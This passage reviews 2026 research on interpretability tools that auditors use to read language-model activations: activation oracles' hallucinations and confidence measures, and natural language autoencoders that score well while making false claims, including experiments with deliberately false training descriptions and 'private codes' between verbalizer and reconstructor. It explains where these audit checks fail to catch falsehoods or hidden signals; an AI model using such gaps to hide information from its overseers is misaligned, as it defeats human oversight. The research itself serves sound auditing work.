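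With all four changes, the score was 0.435. The new questions address the cause of invention most directly, because they are meant to reward the oracle for using the activation. Sonnet had only the text to judge which questions the activation could answer, so some probably still rewarded guessing.

Bauer and colleagues report that their score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Hallucination increased at first, because the new questions led the oracle to make more specific claims, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Doubling the signal produced the final gain, from 79% to about 85%.

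The 84.6% score is an average over four tests: whether an answer is obviously wrong, whether the oracle identifies the subject of a problem, whether it detects missing information, and whether it predicts a hidden number. It is not the percentage of the oracle's claims that are true. An oracle that recognized that a problem was about plates but invented the number of plates could still do well on some of these tests.

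The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement from a low starting point, but many answers must still be vague. Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. They also warn that the judge models are unreliable on open-ended answers and that the improved oracles still hallucinate often.

The oracle also hallucinated less when it was given activations from more token positions, and the reduction was roughly proportional to the number of positions. The researchers tried further training with preference training and reinforcement learning, but this was unstable or helped on some tests and hurt on others, mainly because the judge models couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

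### Five measures of confidence

Oracles can be wrong, so it would help to know when to believe them. In May 2026, Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. They used the Taboo test because each answer is clearly right or wrong. Combining 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target model and 3 questions to the oracle gave them 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles. The oracles read two Qwen and two Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

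The five methods work as follows:

- **Listed candidates.** The researchers calculate the probability that the oracle would write each of the twenty words and choose the most likely one. Its share of the total is the confidence.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers the same question twenty times with some randomness. The confidence is the share of the most common answer.
- **Answer probability.** The oracle answers once, and the researchers multiply the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.
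- **Scored labels.** They ask the oracle how confident it is, but compare the probabilities of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of letting it write a reply. The version in the table uses the probability of "very high".
- **Stated number.** The oracle writes its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

They judged each method by its AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and by its calibration error. To calculate this error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

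calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If an oracle gives every answer a confidence of 90% and 22% are right, the error is 0.68. The ranges below cover all four oracles, with agreement measured at the usual sampling temperature of 1.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
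| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Scored labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless, because the one for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The researchers then measured the probability of each of the five labels instead. "Very high" was nearly always the most likely, but its exact probability still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. As with the sycophancy questions, the oracle's probabilities contained information that its written answer left out.

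Listing the candidates worked best and also made the answers more accurate. In free text, the oracle can write words that aren't candidates, and these may be more likely than the secret word. Suppose it gives the non-candidate word "secret" a probability of 50%, "blue" 10% and the other nineteen candidates 5% in total. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret", but among the candidates it is "blue", with a confidence of 0.10/0.15, or 67%.

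The real errors followed this pattern. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers contained none of the twenty words. The oracles wrote things like "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all. Listing the candidates recovered the correct word in 32% to 48% of these cases. But this method always picks a word from the list, even when the real secret isn't on it, and may give that wrong word high confidence.

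These errors also make the Taboo test unusually easy for confidence measures. On Qwen3-8B, the oracle's single free-text answers were right 41.4% of the time, and only about 2% of the wrong answers named another candidate. An answer that named any of the twenty words was therefore right about 97% of the time. Some of the measures' success may come from giving low confidence to answers like "password", which an auditor would reject anyway. We can't tell from the study how well they would detect a believable false name such as "Smith".

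With enough known answers, an auditor can also rescale a confidence score to match the observed accuracy. One such score is the answer probability, which needs only one answer from the oracle, compared with twenty for agreement. When researchers fitted a standard rescaling on a random half of the Qwen3-8B samples and tested it on the other half, the calibration error of the answer probability fell from 0.258 to 0.018. But both halves contained the same secret words. When the researchers fitted the rescaling on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. The second test is closer to the situation of an auditor looking for an unknown secret.

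Calibration alone isn't enough. On Qwen3-8B, rescaling reduced the calibration error of the oracle's stated confidence to 0.009, lower than the answer probability's. But the oracle had stated nearly the same number every time, so rescaling replaced it with the average accuracy. This was accurate for the answers as a whole but didn't help an auditor choose which answers to believe.

### When repeated answers agree but are wrong

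Auditors often have neither a list of candidate answers nor examples with known answers. Torrielli and colleagues recommend that they measure confidence by how often repeated samples agree. Bauer and colleagues use the same signal as a filter, keeping an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agree. On their version of Taboo, accuracy rose from 46.6% across all cases to 94.3% among those that passed the filter, but only 19.4% passed. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 other correct answers.

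Checking for agreement works when the oracle gives varied answers to activations it can't read, but fails when it defaults to one answer, because the share of samples that agree measures how likely the oracle is to repeat itself. Suppose the oracle in the arithmetic test writes "10" with a probability of 95% for every problem. At least 8 of 10 samples will then be "10" about 99% of the time. The filter would pass nearly all of these answers, even though nearly all of them would be wrong.

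The sampling temperature can produce the same false agreement. For a one-word answer, sampling at temperature T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one word has a probability of 60% and another 40%, then at T = 0.125 the first has

0.6⁸ / (0.6⁸ + 0.4⁸) ≈ 0.96

so a slight preference looks like near certainty. On Gemma-2-9B, the calibration error of agreement was 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.054 at 1.5, although accuracy was about 22% at both. Torrielli and colleagues also tried a more elaborate sampling method that favours likely answers even more strongly. At its most extreme setting, all ten runs ended on the same answer, whether it was right or wrong.

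They found that five secret words with known answers are enough to choose a reasonable temperature. The best value ranged from 1.0 for the Qwen3-8B oracle to 2.0 for the Qwen3.6-27B one. A higher temperature reduces agreement in general, but it can't tell a stock answer from one that depends on the activation. For that, an auditor again needs a control with an unrelated activation h′, this time comparing the probabilities of the original answer a:

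log P(a | h, question) − log P(a | h′, question)

The difference would be close to zero for the "10" in the arithmetic test, no matter how often the samples agreed, but it should be clearly positive for a secret word that the oracle had recovered. None of the five measures includes this comparison.

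## Decoders trained to start from false descriptions

A decoder learns its stock answers during training. An NLA's training begins with a warm start, in which it learns to imitate descriptions that another model wrote after reading the text. Two researchers tested how much the finished decoder depends on those descriptions by altering them. When the descriptions were deliberately false, the resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, but nearly everything it wrote was wrong.

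### What the warm start teaches

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that would help a language model continue a passage, and asked it to focus on what that model must be "thinking about" where the passage ends. They admit that this wording "deliberately leads the witness". A plain request would have produced a summary of the passage, and they wanted something closer to a report on a model's internal state because the verbalizer would later have to write such reports.

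Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so its reports are guesses. For example, the prompt suggests features such as the expectation of a third item when a passage has announced a list of three and included only two. Opus can tell from the passage that an item is missing, but not whether the target model has tracked the count. The verbalizer learns to report the expectation either way.

Such guesses are riskier for conversations, where Opus would have to imagine what an AI assistant infers about its user. The researchers therefore mainly used ordinary text for the warm start, hoping that the remaining biases would be more benign.

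The warm start uses the same kind of loss that taught the clinical decoders to write "Smith", so the verbalizer also learns how often to include a detail. Suppose it can identify a passage's subject as the Joseon court but can't identify the year, and 60% of Opus's descriptions of such passages include a date. The verbalizer will learn to include a date 60% of the time too, drawing from the years that are common in those descriptions.

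The verbalizer also learns to make confident statements. The prompt allowed words like "often" and "typically" only to express a model's uncertainty about what comes next. Opus was given the passage, so it had no need to hedge about its contents. The verbalizer's training examples therefore contained many confident statements about the text and few, if any, that showed how to describe a date it can't read.

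Researchers still use much the same procedure. For the NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two or three features for each of five positions in 100,000 documents.

### A fixed sentence about Carthage

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, an Alignment Forum post, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) changed only these descriptions in the training. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 documents. A control NLA learned from ordinary descriptions.

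In the simplest experiment, they ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line borrowed from the Roman senator Cato the Elder. They picked a view that no current model is likely to hold, so if the finished NLA expressed it, it would have to come from the warm start. The verbalizer reliably added the sentence after the warm start, but stopped completely within the first 100 of the 780 steps of reconstruction training.

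The reconstruction error explains why. For a given description z, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the activations that lead to that description, E[h | z]. The best score that a reconstructor can reach is therefore

FVE = 1 − E[ ‖h − E[h | z]‖² ] / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

A sentence that appears in every description doesn't help identify which activation is being described, so it leaves E[h | z] unchanged and adds nothing to the score. But it takes up about ten of the 150 tokens allowed. When the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, a version without the sentence can use those tokens to describe the passage. That version will tend to score better, so training makes it more likely.

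Zhang and Turner then tried something harder to remove, asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. For a passage leading up to a list, Claude wrote of momentum "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of the NLA's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, only 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither praised Carthage. The researchers suspect that the metaphors disappeared for a similar reason, since a description can convey "a list is coming" in fewer tokens without them.

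These results are mildly reassuring about biases that are the same for every text. They provide little evidence that training favors truth, because a true remark that never varies, such as that the passage consists of words, would be just as useless to the reconstructor. A bias that varies with the text could survive. Suppose Opus wrote, for every passage containing an exam question, that the target model suspects a test. The reconstructor could use that remark as a sign that the passage contains an exam question, so training could keep the remark even if it were always false.

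### Descriptions made false on purpose

For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to work out the important features of each passage as before, but then to write entirely false nonsense related to them. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude traced them to Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century and invented a list of required materials that included silk and glue.

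Claude was told to describe the end of the passage falsely, but it almost always quoted the last words correctly. For example, it correctly said that the arpilleras passage ends in "wheat", but placed the word in a digression about Japanese pottery.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 texts that they hadn't used in training and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims. Claude scored each claim from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true), with lenient partial credit, and skipped claims it couldn't check. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text or the world, because they couldn't tell whether it was true of the model's computation.

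| | Control | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

At first, the reconstructor predicted activations much less accurately from the false descriptions, as the first row shows. Reconstruction training then closed almost the whole gap in FVE, the only measure it optimises, but 99.3% of the claims made by the NLA that started from false descriptions were still implausible. The other NLA made about eleven times as many plausible claims.

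The verbalizer learned to write false descriptions almost as easily as ordinary ones. Its loss per token after the warm start was 1.43, compared with 1.39 for the control, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 24% instead of 25%. Zhang and Turner found this surprising and don't have an explanation. It may be partly because much of any description, true or false, is predictable from its own earlier words.

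The control's decline is more troubling for ordinary NLAs because nobody had tampered with its descriptions. Reconstruction training cut its share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds. This result agrees with the rising rate of false claims that Lek and colleagues found in small open models, but not with the flat rate that Anthropic found.

Some of that decline may reflect worse writing, since the judge scored nonsensical claims as zero and NLAs' prose gets worse during training. Training may also have replaced accurate remarks with ones more useful to the reconstructor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests a similar trade-off for Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

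### One passage, two descriptions

One of the test passages is fitness advice. It recommends Manual Resistance, a kind of strength exercise, straight after using a training machine. Its example is a set on a machine called the Pendulum Squat Pro followed by an exercise for the outer thigh, and it breaks off in the middle of a word, at "a manual exer". These are the main claims that the two NLAs made from the activation at the last token:

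| | Control | Trained from false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Marketing for exercise and rehabilitation equipment for elderly or disabled people | A book about designing exercise books for rehabilitation |
| Supposed quotation | "requiring a lengthy exer" | "include a general exer" |
| Ending | Breaks off at "exer", probably "exercise routine" | Breaks off at "exer", part of "exerise routine" |

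Both NLAs recovered the general subject and the exact final token, and both invented a quotation around that token. The control's description is somewhat better because it describes a routine that combines exercises, which is the point of the passage, while the other NLA invents a book. Zhang and Claude Opus 4.8 both judged the control's description more likely. But an auditor without the passage would have little reason to prefer it.

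The example also seems at odds with the 99.3% figure. If a description makes five claims and one correctly identifies the last token, the judge should score it at about 20%. The NLA trained from false descriptions averaged 0.7%, so either it usually got the last token wrong, unlike in this example, or the judge gave it almost no credit for getting it right. The judge may have counted a correct token inside a false quotation as part of a single false claim. If so, the 0.7% fairly reflects how misleading the claims are but understates how much correct information they contain.

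### True endings and false claims that follow a pattern

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the high FVE, and both could be right. One is that a few true words, most likely those at the end of the passage, are enough to rebuild most of the activation. The descriptions typically have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. In earlier tests they cite, removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others barely affected it.

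They then trained an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each of Claude's ordinary descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the 0.70 that the control reached after its full training. So most of the score doesn't require the paragraphs about genre and subject. But the last paragraph covers the phrase that the last word belongs to and what is likely to come next, as well as the word itself, and the verbalizer could have learned to fit other information into it during training.

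*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of a text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, so an NLA could score fairly well by copying the end of the passage. The paper's baseline NLA copied much less. The longest run of tokens that its descriptions shared with the text averaged 2.8, and correct endings of that length may explain much of an FVE near 0.7, but perhaps not all of it.

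The warm start in the false-description experiment supports the same conclusion. Claude's false descriptions quoted the ending correctly almost every time, but the reconstructor scored only 0.33 with them. Reconstruction training must have taught the verbalizer to convey more than the ending, or taught the reconstructor to make better use of the information already in the descriptions.

The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a way that the reconstructor can learn. In a simple example, every text is about dogs, baking, law or opera, equally often, and each topic has its own activation, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. The verbalizer always writes "baking" for dogs, "law" for baking, "opera" for law and "dogs" for opera, so every description is false. But the reconstructor can learn which topic each description stands for, so E[h | z] equals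 the original activation and the FVE is 1.

If the verbalizer instead picks one of the three wrong topics at random, "baking" indicates only that the text isn't about baking. The average squared error is then 2/3, compared with 3/4 for always guessing the mean activation, and the FVE drops to 1 − (2/3)/(3/4) ≈ 0.11. The score rewards a consistent link between text and activation, which consistently false descriptions can provide.

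Anthropic's paraphrasing test for a hidden code would miss a rule like this. A paraphrase of "the text is about baking" is still about baking, so the reconstructor would still map it to dogs.

Real false claims are less orderly, but they still carry information about the passage because Claude was told to write nonsense related to it. An invented history of a textile craft, for example, indicates a text about textiles. Zhang and Turner suggest there may also be subtler signals, which they compare to subliminal learning. In that effect, a model prompted to prefer a certain animal also comes to favour certain numbers, and a second model trained on those number preferences picks up the preference for the animal. But a shared theme could be enough to explain their results.

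A follow-up experiment in the discussion of the post used a warm start that trained the verbalizer to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the text instead of a description. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact tokens, but the verbalizer was bad at recovering them, and the pair together scored 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new control. Reconstruction training then brought both NLAs to 0.67.

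The finished verbalizer wrote imitation text. For a passage on paleo recipes, it invented advice about a paleo cookbook and ended on the correct last token. For a quotation from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it got the theme wrong and wrote about friendship, but it matched the tone of an old translation and correctly ended with the quotation's last words, "It will be better for". So the same score can accompany a mostly true ending, on-topic falsehoods or pastiche.

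Editing the descriptions from the falsely trained NLA could separate the two explanations. Replacing the correct ending with a wrong one would show how much the score depends on true words. Keeping the ending but replacing the other paragraphs with ones from the description of an unrelated passage would show how much the score depends on the pattern of false claims.

### How far the result reaches

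The experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA reached an FVE of 0.75. The difference between 0.68 and 0.70 is also too small to interpret. The control in the follow-up reached only 0.67, possibly because of randomness in training, so the falsely trained NLA may not have been worse at reconstruction.

The accuracy figures depend on a single judge model, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that the post doesn't establish whether that judge is valid. The judge scored both NLAs in the same way, so its errors would have to differ greatly between them to create the gap between 7.6% and 0.7%. The absolute rates are less reliable than the gap, and they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's much higher rates for Opus 4.6, which came from a different judge that sorted claims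 by how specific they were.

The penalty for drifting from the warm start also complicates the comparison. The falsely trained NLA had learned to make things up in its warm start, so the penalty discouraged it from becoming accurate. Replacing false claims with true ones means changing much of the description, whereas dropping a fixed sentence about Carthage takes one change. The rise from 0.08% to 0.7% suggests that reconstruction may reward true claims slightly, but in this experiment the reward was too weak to overcome a warm start on false descriptions.

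That defence doesn't work for the control. Its penalty favoured the warm-start verbalizer, which was right 21% of the time, but reconstruction training still moved the control towards descriptions that were right 7.6% of the time.

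## Whether the reconstruction score catches a false claim

An NLA's reconstruction score does not directly measure accuracy. The NLA trained from false descriptions scored high although nearly all of its claims were wrong, but it was built to fail. An auditor is more likely to have an ordinary NLA and a high-scoring description containing one important claim, such as that the model has decided to soften some bad news. The auditor needs to know whether the score would have been lower if that claim were false.

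### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score might not catch a false claim. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two parts, that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. If we instead replace the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed vector. Researchers could distinguish the original claim from the false one by suppressing the activation,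 because the two claims imply different changes in the model's reply.

Even a true description can identify an activation without explaining it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates why Claude Haiku 3.5 represented Texas in the experiment about the state capital. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, both would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is idealised, since a real activation holds more than Texas and the two phrases would produce somewhat different vectors.

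One objection is that words about an activation's role do affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word moved the reconstruction to a different region of activation space, and that the model's behaviour, not the score, showed what that region does.

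The argument shows that a false claim may not lower the reconstruction score, but not how often this happens. If false claims usually move the rebuilt vector away from the true one, the score is still a useful check. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether they do.

### Changing 1,517 claims one at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on web text. A language model picked out the specific claims in the NLA's descriptions. Another model, Gemma-4-12B, rewrote each description, changing only one claim. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from each version.

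The score in this test is based on the cosine of the angle between the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original h, after subtracting the average activation:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f)

Here f is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and the activations of unrelated texts, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match in direction. The released NLA averaged 0.84, which corresponds to an FVE of about 0.71 (0.84²).

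If z is the description and c is one of its claims, the grounding of c is the fall in the score when c changes:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if this fall exceeded a threshold, and tried three thresholds:

| Fall in score required | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

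At the middle threshold, only about 32 of the 1,517 claims affected the reconstruction score. Random variation probably didn't cause these effects, since 95% of the changes in a noise test were smaller than 0.017.

The result depends heavily on how careful the edits are. Dingeto first tried a different model as the editor, and only 68.4% of its edits changed the intended claim and nothing else. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote nearby text, which made grounding look about seven times as common. With Gemma-4-12B as the editor, 99.3% of the edits were valid. Another version of the test takes less compute and needs no editor. It replaces the words of a claim with neutral filler and measures the score again, and its results agreed almost perfectly with those of the full test.

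The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test often misses content that is there. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation encoded a certain topic, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the test misses grounded claims at the same rate, the real share would be between 1.6%/0.28 and 4.2%/0.28, or about 6% to 15%. This correction is rough, since a topic may be easier or harder to detect than a name, but even with it, most specific claims have no measurable effect.

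Repetition could also hide some effects, as it could in Anthropic's deletion test, because changing one mention of a word leaves the others in place. The test measures how much a claim adds to the rest of the description. That can be very little even when several claims together matter a lot.

Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to find out what the score depends on:

| Change to the description | Score |
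|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.75 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 0.70 |
| Function words such as "the" and "of" masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The table shows that meaning affects the score more than exact wording does, but it doesn't establish Dingeto's conclusion that the score depends mainly on the gist. The masked content words include names and numbers as well as words for the topic, so masking them all doesn't separate the effect of the gist from the effect of the details. The specific claims, taken together, could still contribute substantially to the score.

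### Details that the activation may not hold

The score can't favour the right name or date if the activation doesn't contain it. To check whether it does, Dingeto trained linear probes to recover specific facts and the gist from the activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. Averaging the activations over many positions raised the rate for the gist to about 50%. The rate for specific facts stayed at about 6% at every layer tested from 16 to 27.

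This changes what the 2% means. If an activation conveys a sixteenth-century arrest at the Joseon court but not the year, descriptions that give the year as 1519 and 1520 fit it equally well, and the true one would not score higher even with a perfect reconstructor. The problem is that the verbalizer named a year at all. The score barely penalises such a placeholder, as long as it doesn't move the reconstruction off the topic.

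Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so Dingeto also took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and passed the activations through the model's own output layer, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. The correct token was among the top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer that the NLA describes, and in 10.1% at layer 27, near the end of the network. An NLA for a later layer might therefore recover a few more details, but by this measure about nine in ten would still be missing.

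### A line-up of rival descriptions

Dingeto's thresholds would miss a tiny but consistent effect. If a true claim always scored slightly better than a false one, an auditor could still use the score to choose between two versions of a claim. Kevin Denamganaï tested for such an effect in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* by applying a released NLA for the same model to conversations between users and chatbots.

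Each trial is a line-up of descriptions. The reconstructor turns each candidate into a vector, and the candidate whose vector is closest in angle to the real activation wins. One candidate is the verbalizer's own description of that activation, which counts as the true one. Its rivals were of several kinds:

| The original competes with | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other conversations | 100% (320 of 320) |
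| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |

The first row covers 40 conversations, each with eight rivals. The NLA's descriptions identify their activations extremely well, as Chalnev's did in the test with 1,000 activations.

For the second row, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the original description to make one claim false. In one case, it changed the topic of a question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance and left the other eight claims unchanged. Many rewrites only swapped synonyms, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so the result includes only rewrites that a judge model confirmed had changed the meaning. These made up 48% of the one-claim rewrites and covered 35 conversations.

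With so few conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the score may do no better than chance. Falsifying two or four claims didn't clearly improve the results, which ranged from 56% to 64%. But the rewriter changed only one or two words in these rivals as well, so this was a weak test of heavily falsified descriptions.

When the reconstructor had to match a description to one of 40 activations, it chose correctly 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time with the false versions. An auditor who took a correct match as a sign of accuracy would therefore accept the false versions as readily as the originals.

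The second row may show a weak signal of truth. Fluent false claims were easier to reject than mechanical word swaps, and all six ways of swapping words gave results close to 50%. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, since word swaps often produce odd sentences. If the reconstructor merely favored unedited text, the original should have beaten the word-swapped versions too. But the evidence is thin, with p-values between 0.048 and 0.096 in the direct comparisons.

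A more serious problem is that the experiment assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true. In Zhang and Turner's tests on an NLA for the same model, only 7.6% of the claims were plausible. If a claim was already false, changing it replaces one falsehood with another, and there is no reason for the original to win more than half of the time. Let q be the share of altered claims that were true to begin with, and p the chance that the score prefers a true claim to a false one. We would then expect

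0.602 = q × p + (1 − q) × 0.5

If q were 0.3, a hypothetical figure, p would be 0.84, and the score would be a fairly good test of true claims. We therefore can't use the 60.2% to assess how well the score detects falsehood until we know how many of the originals were right. A cleaner experiment would be to replace the verbalizer's false claims with the correct facts from the text and measure whether the score rises.

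Dingeto changed claims without first checking that they were true, so this test has a similar weakness. But the small effects Dingeto found apply to the claims that NLAs really make, which are the ones an auditor has to judge. Both studies tested claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was planning or believed.

### Why one false claim costs so little

Denamganaï measured how far an edit moves the rebuilt activation, and the geometry explains why the score hardly changes. The vector rebuilt from the original description is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing a single token moves the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, in a direction that is 87.8 degrees from the direction of the existing error. If we treat that as a right angle, the new error follows from

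cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ 0.92718 × 0.99961 ≈ 0.92682

which gives 22.055 degrees. The error has grown by only about 0.06 degrees, the same as the average increase for the rivals with one false claim. If the edit had moved the vector directly away from the true activation, the error would have grown by the full 1.6 degrees.

These activations have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The measured right angle is therefore close to what we would expect if the direction of the edit had little to do with the direction of the error.

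The calculation also suggests why an edited description can score better or worse than the original in individual comparisons. If the movement tilts about two degrees from the perpendicular towards the true activation, the tilt cancels the 0.06-degree loss, and any greater tilt makes the edited description score better. The wording of the new claim could easily cause a tilt this small.

We can also see why Dingeto's test found so few grounded claims. When the error is 22 degrees, it must grow by almost 3 degrees for the cosine to fall by 0.02. That is about fifty times the average increase for a false claim. The comparison is approximate because Dingeto subtracts the average activation before measuring the angle.

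Light paraphrases that left all the claims intact increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as a false claim did. Someone comparing two descriptions by their scores would therefore tend to prefer a false one in the verbalizer's own words to an accurate one in different words.

### Private codes between the two halves

So far the false claims have had almost no effect on the reconstruction. A false claim can also improve the reconstruction if the verbalizer and reconstructor use it as a signal for something else. Dingeto calls this a private code and looked for it in a setting where every correct answer is known.

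Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 very short stories, then trained an NLA on the models' activations. A program made each story by filling a template with a name, place, object, activity and ending from fixed lists. Each activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain the last two.

In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's description scored 0.94:

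| Claim in the description | Correct? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

Three of the false claims affect the reconstruction score, but the only true one hardly does. "Paint" affects it most, even though the activation comes from a point in the text before the activity and can't reveal it. The reconstructor must be using the word as a sign of something else. For example, it might have learned that "paint" tends to go with a certain combination of name and place.

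Codes like this appeared in all five runs of the standard training, across two kinds of story. In the parts of the story that carried a code, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never received descriptions from this verbalizer. Grounding for the coded parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. A worse reconstructor would have lowered grounding for the true claims too, so the false words evidently had a special meaning only for the original pair.

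Tests on NLAs for larger models have shown little sign of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing Claude NLA descriptions or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase 60 descriptions and expressed the damage as a percentage of the shift caused by substituting a description of another conversation. The median paraphrase did 2.1% damage, and shuffling the words did 15.2%. The pair may therefore have some convention about word order, although shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning. About 5% of the paraphrases did more than 25% damage, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest.

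These tests are designed to detect codes in word choice, but the code in Mia's story is in the meaning, which a paraphrase preserves. The results for Claude and Qwen therefore make gibberish and secret synonyms unlikely but don't rule out false claims that the reconstructor has learned to interpret.

Swapping in another reconstructor would be a better test, and there is some evidence of this kind for released NLAs. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin reported in a LessWrong post that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. Reconstruction got worse by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reconstruction training. Much of the content is evidently ordinary English that either reconstructor can use. The drop might come from private codes or from differences between the two models.

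The swap can also miss a false claim if both reconstructors had a similar warm start. Suppose the model that wrote the training descriptions often mentioned the Joseon Wangjo Sillok when describing any text about the Joseon court. Two separately trained reconstructors could both learn to treat that name as a sign of Korean history, and the swap would not catch a false mention of it.

### Descriptions written without the activation

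A high reconstruction score may not show that the verbalizer has read anything from the activation. According to a claim circulating on LessWrong, a language model given only the text can write a description that allows about as good a reconstruction as the verbalizer's.

The warm start allows a check because Claude writes the training descriptions without the activation. In Zhang and Turner's control experiment, those descriptions gave an FVE of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the finished NLA. "About as well" therefore slightly overstates the result, but text alone was enough for most of the score. After the warm start, the verbalizer's own descriptions scored much lower, at 0.35 in the follow-up experiment.

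This is unsurprising because the target model computed the activation from the same text, so anyone who knows the text knows a lot about the activation. The verbalizer receives only the activation, so whatever it gets right about a particular passage must come from the activation or from a good guess based on it. But the score can't show that a description goes beyond a summary of the text. Anurin reached a similar conclusion about the released NLAs, attributing much of their reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt.

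Dingeto's results seem to conflict with this, because the reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the original text, compared with 0.84 when given a description. But that reconstructor was trained on descriptions. The reconstructor built for raw text in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* did much better, even with only 12 tokens. The low score in Dingeto's control is probably due more to the unfamiliar format than Dingeto allows.

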